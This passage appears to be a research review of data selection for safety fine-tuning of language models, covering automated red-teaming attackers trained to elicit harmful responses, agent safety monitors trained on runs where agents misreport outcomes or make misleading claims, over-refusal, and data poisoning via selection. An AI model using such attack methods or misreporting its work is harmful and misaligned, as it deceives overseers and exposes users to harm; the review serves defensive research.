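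The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

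In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for keywords. The forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would pass 50% in three cases out of four.

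The forecasting method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten riskiest test prompts resemble the still riskier ones to come. A rare failure mode can violate the second assumption. If a mode accounts for 0.1% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The forecast would then extrapolate from unrelated failures and could be far too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

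*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats this kind of forecasting as complementary to estimating risk for a fixed prompt. A team could use both to compare a model trained on selected data with one trained on random data. The estimated failure probabilities would reveal differences on prompts where both models usually pass, but the test would still have to include prompts from any failure mode that selection missed.

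### Has anyone measured the lost coverage?

The risk that data selection will miss rare failure modes is well established in theory and in experiments with classifiers. Its size in safety fine-tuning is unknown, because no published study appears to have measured how much selection reduces the share of failure modes that the training data represents.

The closest measurement comes from question answering. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice question sets. They chose 1% to 75% of each set, either at random or by one of five difficulty scores, such as how low a probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best.

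To find out why, they grouped the questions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full set with its share of the selected set. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

*P* is the list of cluster shares in the full set, *Q* is the same list for the selected set, and *M* is the average of the two. KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over clusters of P log(P/M). The divergence is 0 when the shares match and grows as they differ more.

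Random selection had the lowest divergence on every dataset, with both models, and at every size. Higher divergence went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations seem to pool selected sets of different sizes. If so, size accounts for part of them, because a larger set usually matches the full data better and also trains a better model. Pandia and colleagues also tried picking one question from each cluster, which did about as well as random selection on the three question sets and beat every other method on Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture of training data.

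These results support the idea that choosing difficult examples narrows the training data, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Larger clusters affect the divergence more. With natural logarithms, leaving out a cluster that holds half the data gives a divergence of 0.22, while leaving out one that holds 0.1% gives about 0.0003. A selection method could therefore miss dozens of rare failure modes and still score almost as well as a random draw. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also an average, so it would hide the same loss.

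A direct experiment would be practical if the researchers knew the failure modes in advance. They could put ten known modes into a pool, each making up 0.1% of the prompts, train models on selected and random sets of the same size, and test each mode separately with prompts written for it. About 75 prompts per mode would be enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one, so the test would need about 750 prompts per model instead of tens of thousands. The experiment would also need several training runs with different random draws, because a random set of 1,000 prompts would miss three or four of the ten modes on average.

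## Can a search for new failures widen coverage?

Searching for new failures can add kinds of harmful behaviour that an existing pool lacks. In one controlled comparison, a recent method found failures that earlier automated attackers had missed. It is still unknown whether the failures it finds match those that users encounter.

Searching for new failures is useful mainly because selection is limited to prompts that already exist, whatever the budget. Developers can instead have one language model write new prompts and keep those that make the target model behave harmfully. This automated red-teaming is a form of active learning, because the target's responses determine which prompts enter the training data. The pool then consists of every prompt the first model could write.

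Existing prompts may also expose very few failures. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate prompts from two public safety datasets, including *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters already responded harmlessly to 98% of the imitations, so 1,024 of them would produce only about 16 failures. The same models responded harmlessly to only 3% of the prompts from another attacker model, which was trained to provoke harmful responses.

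### Why attackers repeat themselves

This kind of automated attacker is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a classifier estimates the probability that the response is harmful. That probability is the attacker's reward.

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to change subject, because another variation on a reliable prompt gets the same reward as a new kind of failure and is much easier to find. Yun and colleagues give examples from three earlier methods. The simplest, REINFORCE, produced nearly the same sentence about network access every time. The second added a reward for novelty, measured by the distance between embeddings. Its prompts varied in detail, but all the examples were about weaknesses in computer networks. The third, a generative flow network (GFlowNet), kept returning to ways of finding out where someone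 lives.

A GFlowNet should produce more variety, because it aims to write prompts in proportion to a score instead of always writing the highest-scoring one. The score for a prompt *x* is

R(x) = p_ref(x) × exp( r(x) / β )

Here *p*_ref is the prompt's probability under the attacker's starting model, which keeps the text natural, and *r* is the average reward. The constant β controls how strongly the reward counts. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally likely at the start, with an average reward of 0.9 for the easy kind and 0.5 for the hard kind. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the easy kind's score is e⁴ (about 55) times as high. Even an attacker that sampled prompts exactly in proportion to their scores would choose the easy kind 98% of the time. Real attackers can do worse, because they learn from prompts they have already written and may hardly ever try the hard kind.

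### Retraining the target during the search

*Active Attacks* reduces the attacker's reward for repeating old successes. Training runs for 5,000 steps in total. After every 1,000 steps, Yun and colleagues fine-tune the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far, then restart the attacker from its original state. If fine-tuning lowers the easy kind's average reward from 0.9 to 0.1 in the example above, the hard kind then scores 55 times as high as the easy kind, instead of the reverse. The restart is meant to stop the attacker from repeating what it learned in earlier rounds. The experiments don't test the restart separately, so its contribution is unclear.

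At the end, they train an attacker to imitate the successful prompts from all rounds and sample 1,024 prompts from it. The target model writes a refusal for each one, and these pairs become its safety examples. Every method in the comparison supplied 1,024 prompts, and the methods that used reinforcement learning received the same number of rewards.

The table shows defence rates, the share of attack prompts that drew a harmless response, averaged over the four target models with three runs each. The first column of results covers six attackers: the four that learned from rewards, one that imitated existing datasets, and one that saw a few example prompts but had no further training.

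| Source of safety examples | All six attackers | GFlowNet's attacks | Active Attacks' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Imitations of existing datasets | 55.8% | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| Novelty reward | 82.9% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The new method used little extra computation. On the smallest target, the repeated fine-tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes to a search of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%.

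The overall averages slightly favour both leading methods, because the six attackers include each method's own. On the four sets of attacks that neither method produced, the defence rate was 94.1% with GFlowNet's data and 99.7% with Active Attacks' data.

Gemma 3 4B, trained on GFlowNet's data, blocked an average of 66.67% of the novelty-seeking attacker's prompts over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.14. This means it blocked essentially every prompt in two runs and none in the third, where the attacker probably settled on a subject that GFlowNet's data did not cover. When trained on Active Attacks' data, the model blocked every prompt in all three runs.

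### The 0.07% and 31.28% figures

The abstract reports that Active Attacks improved "cross-attack success rates" from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. Each figure is one method's success rate against a model trained on the other method's data, so the two are not a before-and-after comparison. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on Active Attacks' data, while Active Attacks' prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on GFlowNet's data.

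The ratio between the two rates is very unstable, because the smaller one appears to represent two successful prompts out of about 3,000. Two more would have halved the ratio. Averaged over all four models, the rates are 0.24% and 28.14%, a ratio of about 117. The 28% rate is more informative than either ratio, because it shows that a model could block nearly all of GFlowNet's attacks and still fail on more than a quarter of those from a broader search. The low rate in the other direction is less surprising. The first round of Active Attacks is a short GFlowNet run, so its data should include many of the same easy failures.

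### What the defence rates leave out

The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, provided the attackers' reward and labeled whether attacks succeeded in the test, so neither the search nor the test would reveal a kind of harm that it misses.

The classifier also mistakes some harmless questions for successful attacks. One published example is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which the classifier labelled "specialized advice". Training the model to refuse such questions raises its defence rate but makes it less useful, and Yun and colleagues don't report how often their trained models refuse harmless questions. One trained model did about as well as before on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests aren't designed to detect over-refusal.

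The search also found prompts in only 6 of Llama Guard 2's 11 categories of harm, and each prompt was only 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Variety levelled off after five rounds, so continuing the same search might not have reached the other five categories. The target may have had no failures in those categories, or the attacker may have been unable to write prompts that exposed them. With a different classifier as the reward, the published examples for the same target included self-harm, which was absent from the original examples.

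Yun and colleagues also used the prompts found against the 1.5B model to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The average defence rate was 98.6% with Active Attacks' data, 76.6% with GFlowNet's and 75.6% with the imitations of existing datasets. On these models, GFlowNet's narrower search was hardly better than imitating existing prompts. However, the test prompts also came from attacks on the 1.5B model, so the result shows that the training transfers to larger models, but not that the search found the larger models' own weaknesses.

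### Filling gaps in a list of failures

Developers can also decide in advance which kinds of failure they want more of. *Data Advisor* (2024), an early example, uses a language model to review the safety data generated so far, identify what is missing, and guide the next batch to fill the gaps. It looks for gaps in the dataset rather than in the target model's behaviour, so it is closer to stratified sampling than to active learning.

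Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of guidance in *StepSafe*. They train a safety monitor for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and working with other agents. Before each action, the monitor lets the agent continue, asks for clarification or stops it. The training data came from recorded runs, in which some kinds of failure were rare.

To find the gaps, the team labelled each unsafe run by the rule the agent broke, the error it made, the resulting harm, and the source of the pressure to act unsafely. They then used GPT-5.6 to write and check 512 new unsafe runs. They took the topics for 328 of these from the monitor's mistakes, both missed violations and false alarms. The other 184 covered categories with too few examples in the data.

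Each unsafe run has a matching safe run that is identical up to the decisive action, where one detail differs, such as whether the agent has permission to share a file. These pairs guard against a monitor that stops every task on a sensitive subject. The refusals in *Active Attacks* do not prevent this.

The new runs changed the mix of unsafe training examples considerably:

| Category | Growth in share of unsafe runs |
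|---|---|
| Misreporting or omitting an outcome | 7.9 times |
| Acting on the wrong state or history | 3.6 times |
| Unsafe response to an incident | 3.2 times |
| Pressure from stored memory | 2.7 times |
| Misleading claims | 2.1 times |
| Unfair treatment | 2.0 times |
| Pressure from another agent | 1.6 times |

Environmental harm and faulty governing policies still had almost no coverage, even though both were on the list. A list also can't direct the search towards a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

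Gu and colleagues report that adding the new runs improved every measure, so the monitor missed fewer violations and interrupted less safe work. The full 4-billion-parameter monitor failed to step in on time in 27.6% of unsafe runs and left 80.0% of safe runs uninterrupted. StepGuard, the strongest earlier open monitor in their comparison, scored 32.7% and 78.5%. The gap also reflects a new training algorithm. The test runs came from five public benchmarks and included none of the generated runs, so this test is more independent than the one in *Active Attacks*.

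The experiment doesn't show that better coverage caused the improvement. The new runs and their twins made up about a third of the 3,184 runs used for reinforcement learning, so the monitor trained without them also had much less data. A fair control would add the same number of new pairs on randomly chosen topics. Results for each category would also help, since the overall scores don't show whether the monitor improved on the failures the new runs were meant to cover.

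Gu and colleagues describe three rounds, but new runs were written only in the first. The other two were for checking and rewording those runs. The study therefore did not test whether training on the new runs exposed further gaps, and finding such gaps is the main reason to repeat a search.

### Building new prompts from current failures

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, repeat the search as the target model changes. They studied four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, after removing the models' safety training. In each round, one helper model writes new prompts based on up to 1,000 existing ones, and a second rewords them to make their purpose less obvious. The target model answers each prompt several times, and automated judges score the answers for safety and helpfulness.

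A prompt goes back into the search only if the target currently fails on it, meaning that at least one response is both unsafe and helpful to the person asking. This excludes prompts that draw only nonsense. The team uses the remaining prompts to seed later rounds and retrain the two helpers. The preference pairs that train the target come from a wider set: all prompts whose responses differ enough in safety or helpfulness. The team removes each original seed prompt after using it, so the search has to move through the whole seed set instead of staying with its first successes.

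After five to eight stages of training, the models had harm scores 17.1% better on attack prompts than models trained on a human-labelled dataset 6 to 11 times as large. Their helpfulness scores were 6.75% lower on those prompts but about the same on harmless ones. Human raters gave the new method safety scores 7.94% higher and helpfulness scores 2.67% higher.

This is weak evidence that searching for current failures helped. The two datasets differ in their prompts, responses and judges, and Saha and colleagues did not train on an equally large set of generated prompts chosen at random. The human-labelled set would also be a poor baseline if most of its preferred responses are unsafe, as Kumar and colleagues found in PKU-SafeRLHF. The method accepts a prompt as new if it shares few words and phrases with earlier ones, so a reworded request on an old subject could pass.

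### Do varied prompts cover the failures users meet?

New wording is much easier to generate than new harmful aims. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,389 adversarial conversations, has only 2,665 distinct harmful aims because its generator works from a fixed list. Such data could help a model recognise known requests in different wordings, but it wouldn't reveal kinds of requests missing from the list.

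Yun and colleagues partly address this by measuring variety across categories of harm. Their measure is, in effect, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories:

1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here *pᵢ* is the share of prompts in category *i*. Six equally common categories give a value of 0.83. Adding a seventh that holds 0.1% of the prompts changes the value by only 0.0003, so rare failures barely affect the measure. Harmless prompts also count as a category, so an attacker whose prompts were half harmless and half about one kind of crime would score 0.5. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the attack success rate.

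Even if every failure a search finds is different, the search can still miss the failures that matter most in use. Suppose one of a model's ten failure modes causes 55% of the harmful responses users receive, and the other nine cause 5% each. A search that finds only the nine rarer modes covers 90% of the modes but 45% of the harmful responses, which is less than a search that finds only the common mode.

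Generated prompts may also differ from real ones in ways that category labels don't capture. A single sentence of at most 20 tokens can't reproduce a failure that develops over a long conversation or depends on an uploaded document. In OpenAI's moderation experiments, labelled production text improved self-harm detection far more than synthetic examples did. An older model wrote those examples, so the gap could be smaller with current models.

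The case for searching is stronger when the concern is deliberate misuse. People who want harmful output try many prompts and reuse the ones that work, much as an automated search does, so ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what they will find. If an automated attacker can find a weakness within a day, a determined person with similar tools probably can too.

A direct test would use failures from real conversations that neither the attacker nor the target saw in training. Developers could train one copy of a model on generated prompts and another on the same number of prompts drawn at random from safety-related traffic, then compare their failure rates on each kind of real failure. They should also measure over-refusal on harmless requests about the same subjects. User reports alone would over-represent the failures that users notice, so the test set would also need failures found by reviewing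 randomly drawn conversations.

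## What does selection cost, and what else does it change?

Scoring a pool of prompts can save money overall when people write the labels, but usually not when a language model writes them. Selection also has less obvious drawbacks. Examples with high scores can be bad ones, data chosen for one model may not suit its successor, and selecting data for usefulness can change how a model handles harmful requests.

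### 320,000 responses for 1,194 prompts

To rank prompts by harmful rate, Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, or 320,000 responses for each model. Three classifiers judged every response, for a total of 960,000 judgements per model. The hard training set for the 8B model had 1,194 prompts, so finding each one took an average of 268 responses and 804 judgements. The harmless prompts required only 12,000 responses, four to each of 3,000 prompts, and 12,000 judgements, since a single classifier checked for refusals.

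More than half of the sampling for the 8B model, about 167,000 responses, went to the 2,607 prompts that never produced a harmful response. A two-stage search would avoid much of this by sampling 16 responses to every prompt, then 48 more only for prompts with at least one harmful response. This would take about 165,000 responses instead of 320,000, by a rough calculation from the published distribution of harmful rates. A prompt with six harmful responses in 64, near the bottom of the hard half, would have an 84% chance of reaching the second stage. Prompts that rarely produce harmful responses would usually drop out, which would reduce coverage.

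The random half of the pool took as much work to build, because it came from the same scored prompts. A team that drew 1,194 prompts at random from the original 5,000 could skip the scoring. It would still need a safe response for each prompt, but the 8B model produced at least one for all but five of the 5,000. Four tries per prompt would usually be enough, which makes about 4,800 responses, one sixty-seventh as many as the scoring required.

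### When selection pays for itself

Selection pays when the labels it saves cost more than scoring the pool. Suppose the pool has *N* prompts and scoring each one costs *s*. The team selects *n* of them, a label costs *c*, and each selected example replaces *r* random ones. Selection then costs *Ns* + *nc*, and an equally useful random set costs *rnc*. Selection is cheaper when

(r − 1) n c > N s

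The prices below are illustrative. If a response and its three judgements together cost $0.0005, scoring 5,000 prompts with 64 responses each costs $160. If each selected example replaces 1.3 random ones, a typical ratio in Pham and colleagues' experiments with a different selection method, the 1,194 selected examples would replace 1,552 random ones, so 358 fewer labels would be needed.

| | Human label | Automatic label |
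|---|---|---|
| Price per label | $5 | $0.00023 |
| Value of 358 saved labels | $1,790 | $0.08 |
| Cost of scoring | $160 | $160 |
| Net result of selection | saves $1,630 | loses about $160 |

The price of automatic labeling is roughly what Pham and colleagues paid for refusals written by GPT-4o mini. Selection and uniform collection break even when a label costs about 45 cents. At $5 per label, selection cuts the total cost by about a fifth.

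The break-even price is sensitive to how many random examples each selected example replaces. If each replaced two, the break-even price would fall to 13 cents per label. If each replaced only one, selection would lose money at any label price. Five rounds of scoring at the same price would cost $800 and raise the break-even price to about $2.23 per label.

The rule counts only the cost of labels and scoring, not any harm from the extra refusals that hard prompts can cause. It also assumes the team already knows *r*. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) point out that a team would need randomly drawn data to check whether a selection method works on its own task, and collecting that data defeats the purpose of selecting. In the example above, a full random comparison set would cost $7,760, more than four times the saving. A team can recover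 some of that cost by training its final model on both sets.

Selection is even harder to justify as a way to save computation. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model over it once. Training on 358 extra examples therefore takes about as much computation as running the model over 1,100 responses, while scoring requires running it over 320,000.

Results are similar on other fine-tuning tasks. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, varied the model size, the amount of training data and the computation used for selection. Many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed computing budget, and methods that needed less computation did better. Gradient scores were worthwhile only when the trained model was about ten times as large as the scoring model, and perplexity scores (which measure how surprising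 a model finds a text) only when it was about five times as large. For an 8B model, the scoring model would therefore have about 0.8 billion parameters for gradient scores or 1.6 billion for perplexity scores. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), similarly reports that computationally intensive scoring makes sense only if enough later training benefits from it, and that simple rules or even random sampling are more efficient on small budgets.

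Scoring with a smaller model is less attractive for harmful rates, because a much smaller model may fail on different prompts.

Lin and colleagues defend their gradient-based method on the grounds that human annotation usually costs far more than computation. Scoring 3,000 pairs to choose 50 can be worth the expense if experts label those 50. It would not be worthwhile with the reward model that labelled the pairs in their experiments, because that model could have labelled all 3,000 cheaply.

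### Errors at the top of the ranking

A high score can mean that an example is useful, but it can also mean that the label is wrong, the meaning is unclear, or the model cannot learn the example. Ranking by score puts all of these cases near the top of the list. Suppose the judges nearly always mistake harmless answers for harmful ones on 20 of the 5,000 prompts in the hardness experiment. Those 20 prompts would be 0.4% of the pool, but about 8% of the 239 prompts that had harmful rates of 60% or more on the 8B model.

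Such errors would also affect the training targets, because the pipeline picks a response that the judges passed. If the judges flag nearly every helpful answer to a prompt, the few responses they pass may well be refusals, and the model would then learn to refuse a request it had been handling properly. These examples would come early in training, when the steps are largest.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, showed how much unlearnable examples can hurt active learning. They tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. The methods included uncertainty scores, disagreement between versions of a model, and core-set selection. Across five models and four datasets, active learning did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. Changing the size of the randomly chosen starting set of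 labeled examples didn't help.

To find out why, the team recorded the probability a model assigned to the correct answer each time it saw an example in training. If the probability stayed low throughout, the model never learned the example. The selection methods tended to choose these examples. Many fell into recognisable groups, which the paper calls collective outliers. Some questions required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside the image. Others were too vague to have one answer, such as "What is on the shelf?"

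Karamcheti and colleagues then removed outliers from the pool in stages, and active learning became more efficient as more were removed. This is good evidence that the outliers caused at least part of the problem. Most had reasonable answers that the models could not learn to produce, rather than labelling errors. A stronger model might learn from some of the same questions, so a team can't reuse one list of unlearnable examples indefinitely.

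Safety data contains similar groups, such as requests with an unclear purpose and answers that judges disagree on. A selection method that favours prompts with mixed outcomes will tend to choose these cases, and their conflicting labels will keep them near the top of the ranking after each round.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much selection concentrates label errors in safety data, but the base rate can be very high. Kumar and colleagues checked 92,840 preference pairs from two common datasets and kept only the 11.8% with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The original labels only compared the two responses, so most of the pairs they dropped were not random mistakes. If a model already prefers safe responses, its loss would be highest on pairs that reward the more harmful one, so a loss-based score would rank those pairs highly.

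Difficult preference examples can reduce performance for reasons other than bad labels. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), researchers trained on preference pairs sorted from low to high loss, and performance dropped when training reached the difficult pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% did not prevent the drop, so the researchers concluded that label errors were not its primary cause. Mixing randomly chosen examples into each batch did not help either.

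However, swapping every label can miss errors that affect only a minority of pairs. If 15% of the hardest pairs had reversed labels, the swap would correct those and make the other 85% wrong. The result therefore makes it unlikely that most of the difficult labels were wrong, but a substantial minority could have been. A more sensitive test would have people relabel a few hundred of the highest-scoring pairs and the same number of random ones, then compare the error rates. Teams could do this with their own safety data at modest cost.

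People who plant data in a pool can also exploit the selector, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*.

### Does data chosen for one model suit the next?

Labelled data often outlasts the model that helped choose it. To test how well such data trains a different model, Lowell and colleagues used one model to select training examples by uncertainty, trained a second model on them, and compared the result with training on the same number of random examples. They averaged every result over ten runs.

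They used three kinds of model on four text classification datasets, with a budget of 10% or 20% of the pool. They also tested two models on finding names of people, places and organisations in text. The table shows how often selected data beat random data in their published results.

| Task | Same model chose the data | Different model chose the data |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 17 of 24 | 20 of 48 |
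| Finding names | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In text classification, models trained on data selected by a different model did worse than models trained on random data in 27 of 48 comparisons and tied in one, with a largest loss of 2.6 percentage points. In the name-finding task, selected data beat random data in every comparison but one, which was a tie. So selected data can transfer well to another model, but the team could not have known in advance for which task it would.

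Selected examples can lose their advantage when they are reused to train a successor model. Suppose 1,194 selected examples are worth 1,552 random ones to the model that chose them, but each is worth only 0.9 random examples to its successor. The successor gets the equivalent of about 1,075 random examples, about 480 fewer than if the team had collected 1,552 random examples at the start.

The models in that experiment were small and mostly built in very different ways, whereas successive language models tend to have similar designs. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that sharing selected data between pretrained language models is generally reasonable, but that the gains can disappear or reverse when two models tend to generalise differently. Transfer was more successful when the models chose similar data. This suggests a check that takes little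 compute: before reusing old data, a team could score a sample of the pool with both models and compare the rankings.

The Reddit experiment by Hassan and colleagues supports the more optimistic view. With the generated variations, the clustered method beat random selection by 2.6 points of macro F1 on the model that chose the posts, and by an average of 4.1 points on the other four. All five models are closely related, so this is limited evidence about switching to a less similar model.

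Two copies of the same model can also need different data if they were fine-tuned differently. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained each copy on three separate sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. The sets came from clustering rather than active selection, and the data did not concern safety.

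There is little evidence from safety training on whether data selected using one model helps train another. Yun and colleagues found that attacks on a 1.5B model supplied useful training data for much larger models, but their test attacks came from the same small model. Gupta and colleagues scored the same 5,000 prompts with the 8B and 3B models, so those scores could be used to test transfer. The test would involve training each model on the prompts that were hardest for the other, then comparing the result with training on its own hardest prompts and on a random set.

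### Selecting for usefulness can change safety

Developers usually select fine-tuning data for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting a model to follow instructions better with less training. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) tested whether such selection also changes how the model responds to harmful requests.

The experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that already had instruction training. The pool had about 300,000 examples, which covered conversation, reasoning, coding, factual questions, advice and refusals of unsafe requests. Each method chose examples during training, with the same total number of tokens and training steps. The loss-based method chose examples that the current model predicted poorly. The quality-based method used an outside score for qualities such as clarity and completeness. The diversity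 method chose examples to cover different parts of the pool.

The table gives results for a budget of 10% of the pool, averaged over three seeds.

| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 |
| Highest quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 |
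| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 |
| Balanced | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 |

Choosing examples by loss raised the task score by 2.9 points, but the model would fail to refuse 231 of every 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 188 after random selection. It also refused slightly more harmless requests. Choosing by quality raised the task score slightly more and made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A developer who compared only task scores would miss the eight-point difference between the two methods' refusal rates on harmful requests.

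Zeng and colleagues explain these shifts by treating selection as a change in the weights of the training examples:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. Random selection gives every example the same expected weight. Any other method favours some examples, and so also favours any style or attitude their responses share. Responses containing refusals were 1.47 times as common in the quality-based selection as in the whole pool, and long responses were 1.68 times as common. This is consistent with how the resulting model behaved, since it gave longer answers and refused more often.

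The explanation works less well for loss-based selection. Refusals were 1.25 times as common in the selected examples as in the pool, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests. The high-loss examples may have included many unusual refusals or refusals of harmless requests, which would teach the model little about recognising harm. Counting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately would help test this.

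The balanced method adds a penalty when the selected set's mix of response length, refusals, hedging and similar features differs from the pool's. Like stratified sampling, it stops one type of example from crowding out the others. It kept nearly all the improvement in task score, and refusal rates were within a point of those after random selection.

The safety results need replication. Zeng and colleagues used one base model and don't report how much refusal rates varied between seeds. They also don't tabulate attack success, and a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. If the test had 500 harmful requests, the 4.3-point drop after loss-based selection would have a 95% interval from about −1 to 9 points, before counting variation between training runs.

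Their summary score adds to the uncertainty. It is supposed to combine the changes in eight kinds of behaviour, each divided by the normal variation between random runs. Loss-based selection scored 0.42, which by that formula would mean that all the changes together were less than half the normal variation. The changes in the table look much larger, so either the researchers calculated the score differently or the refusal rates vary a great deal from run to run.
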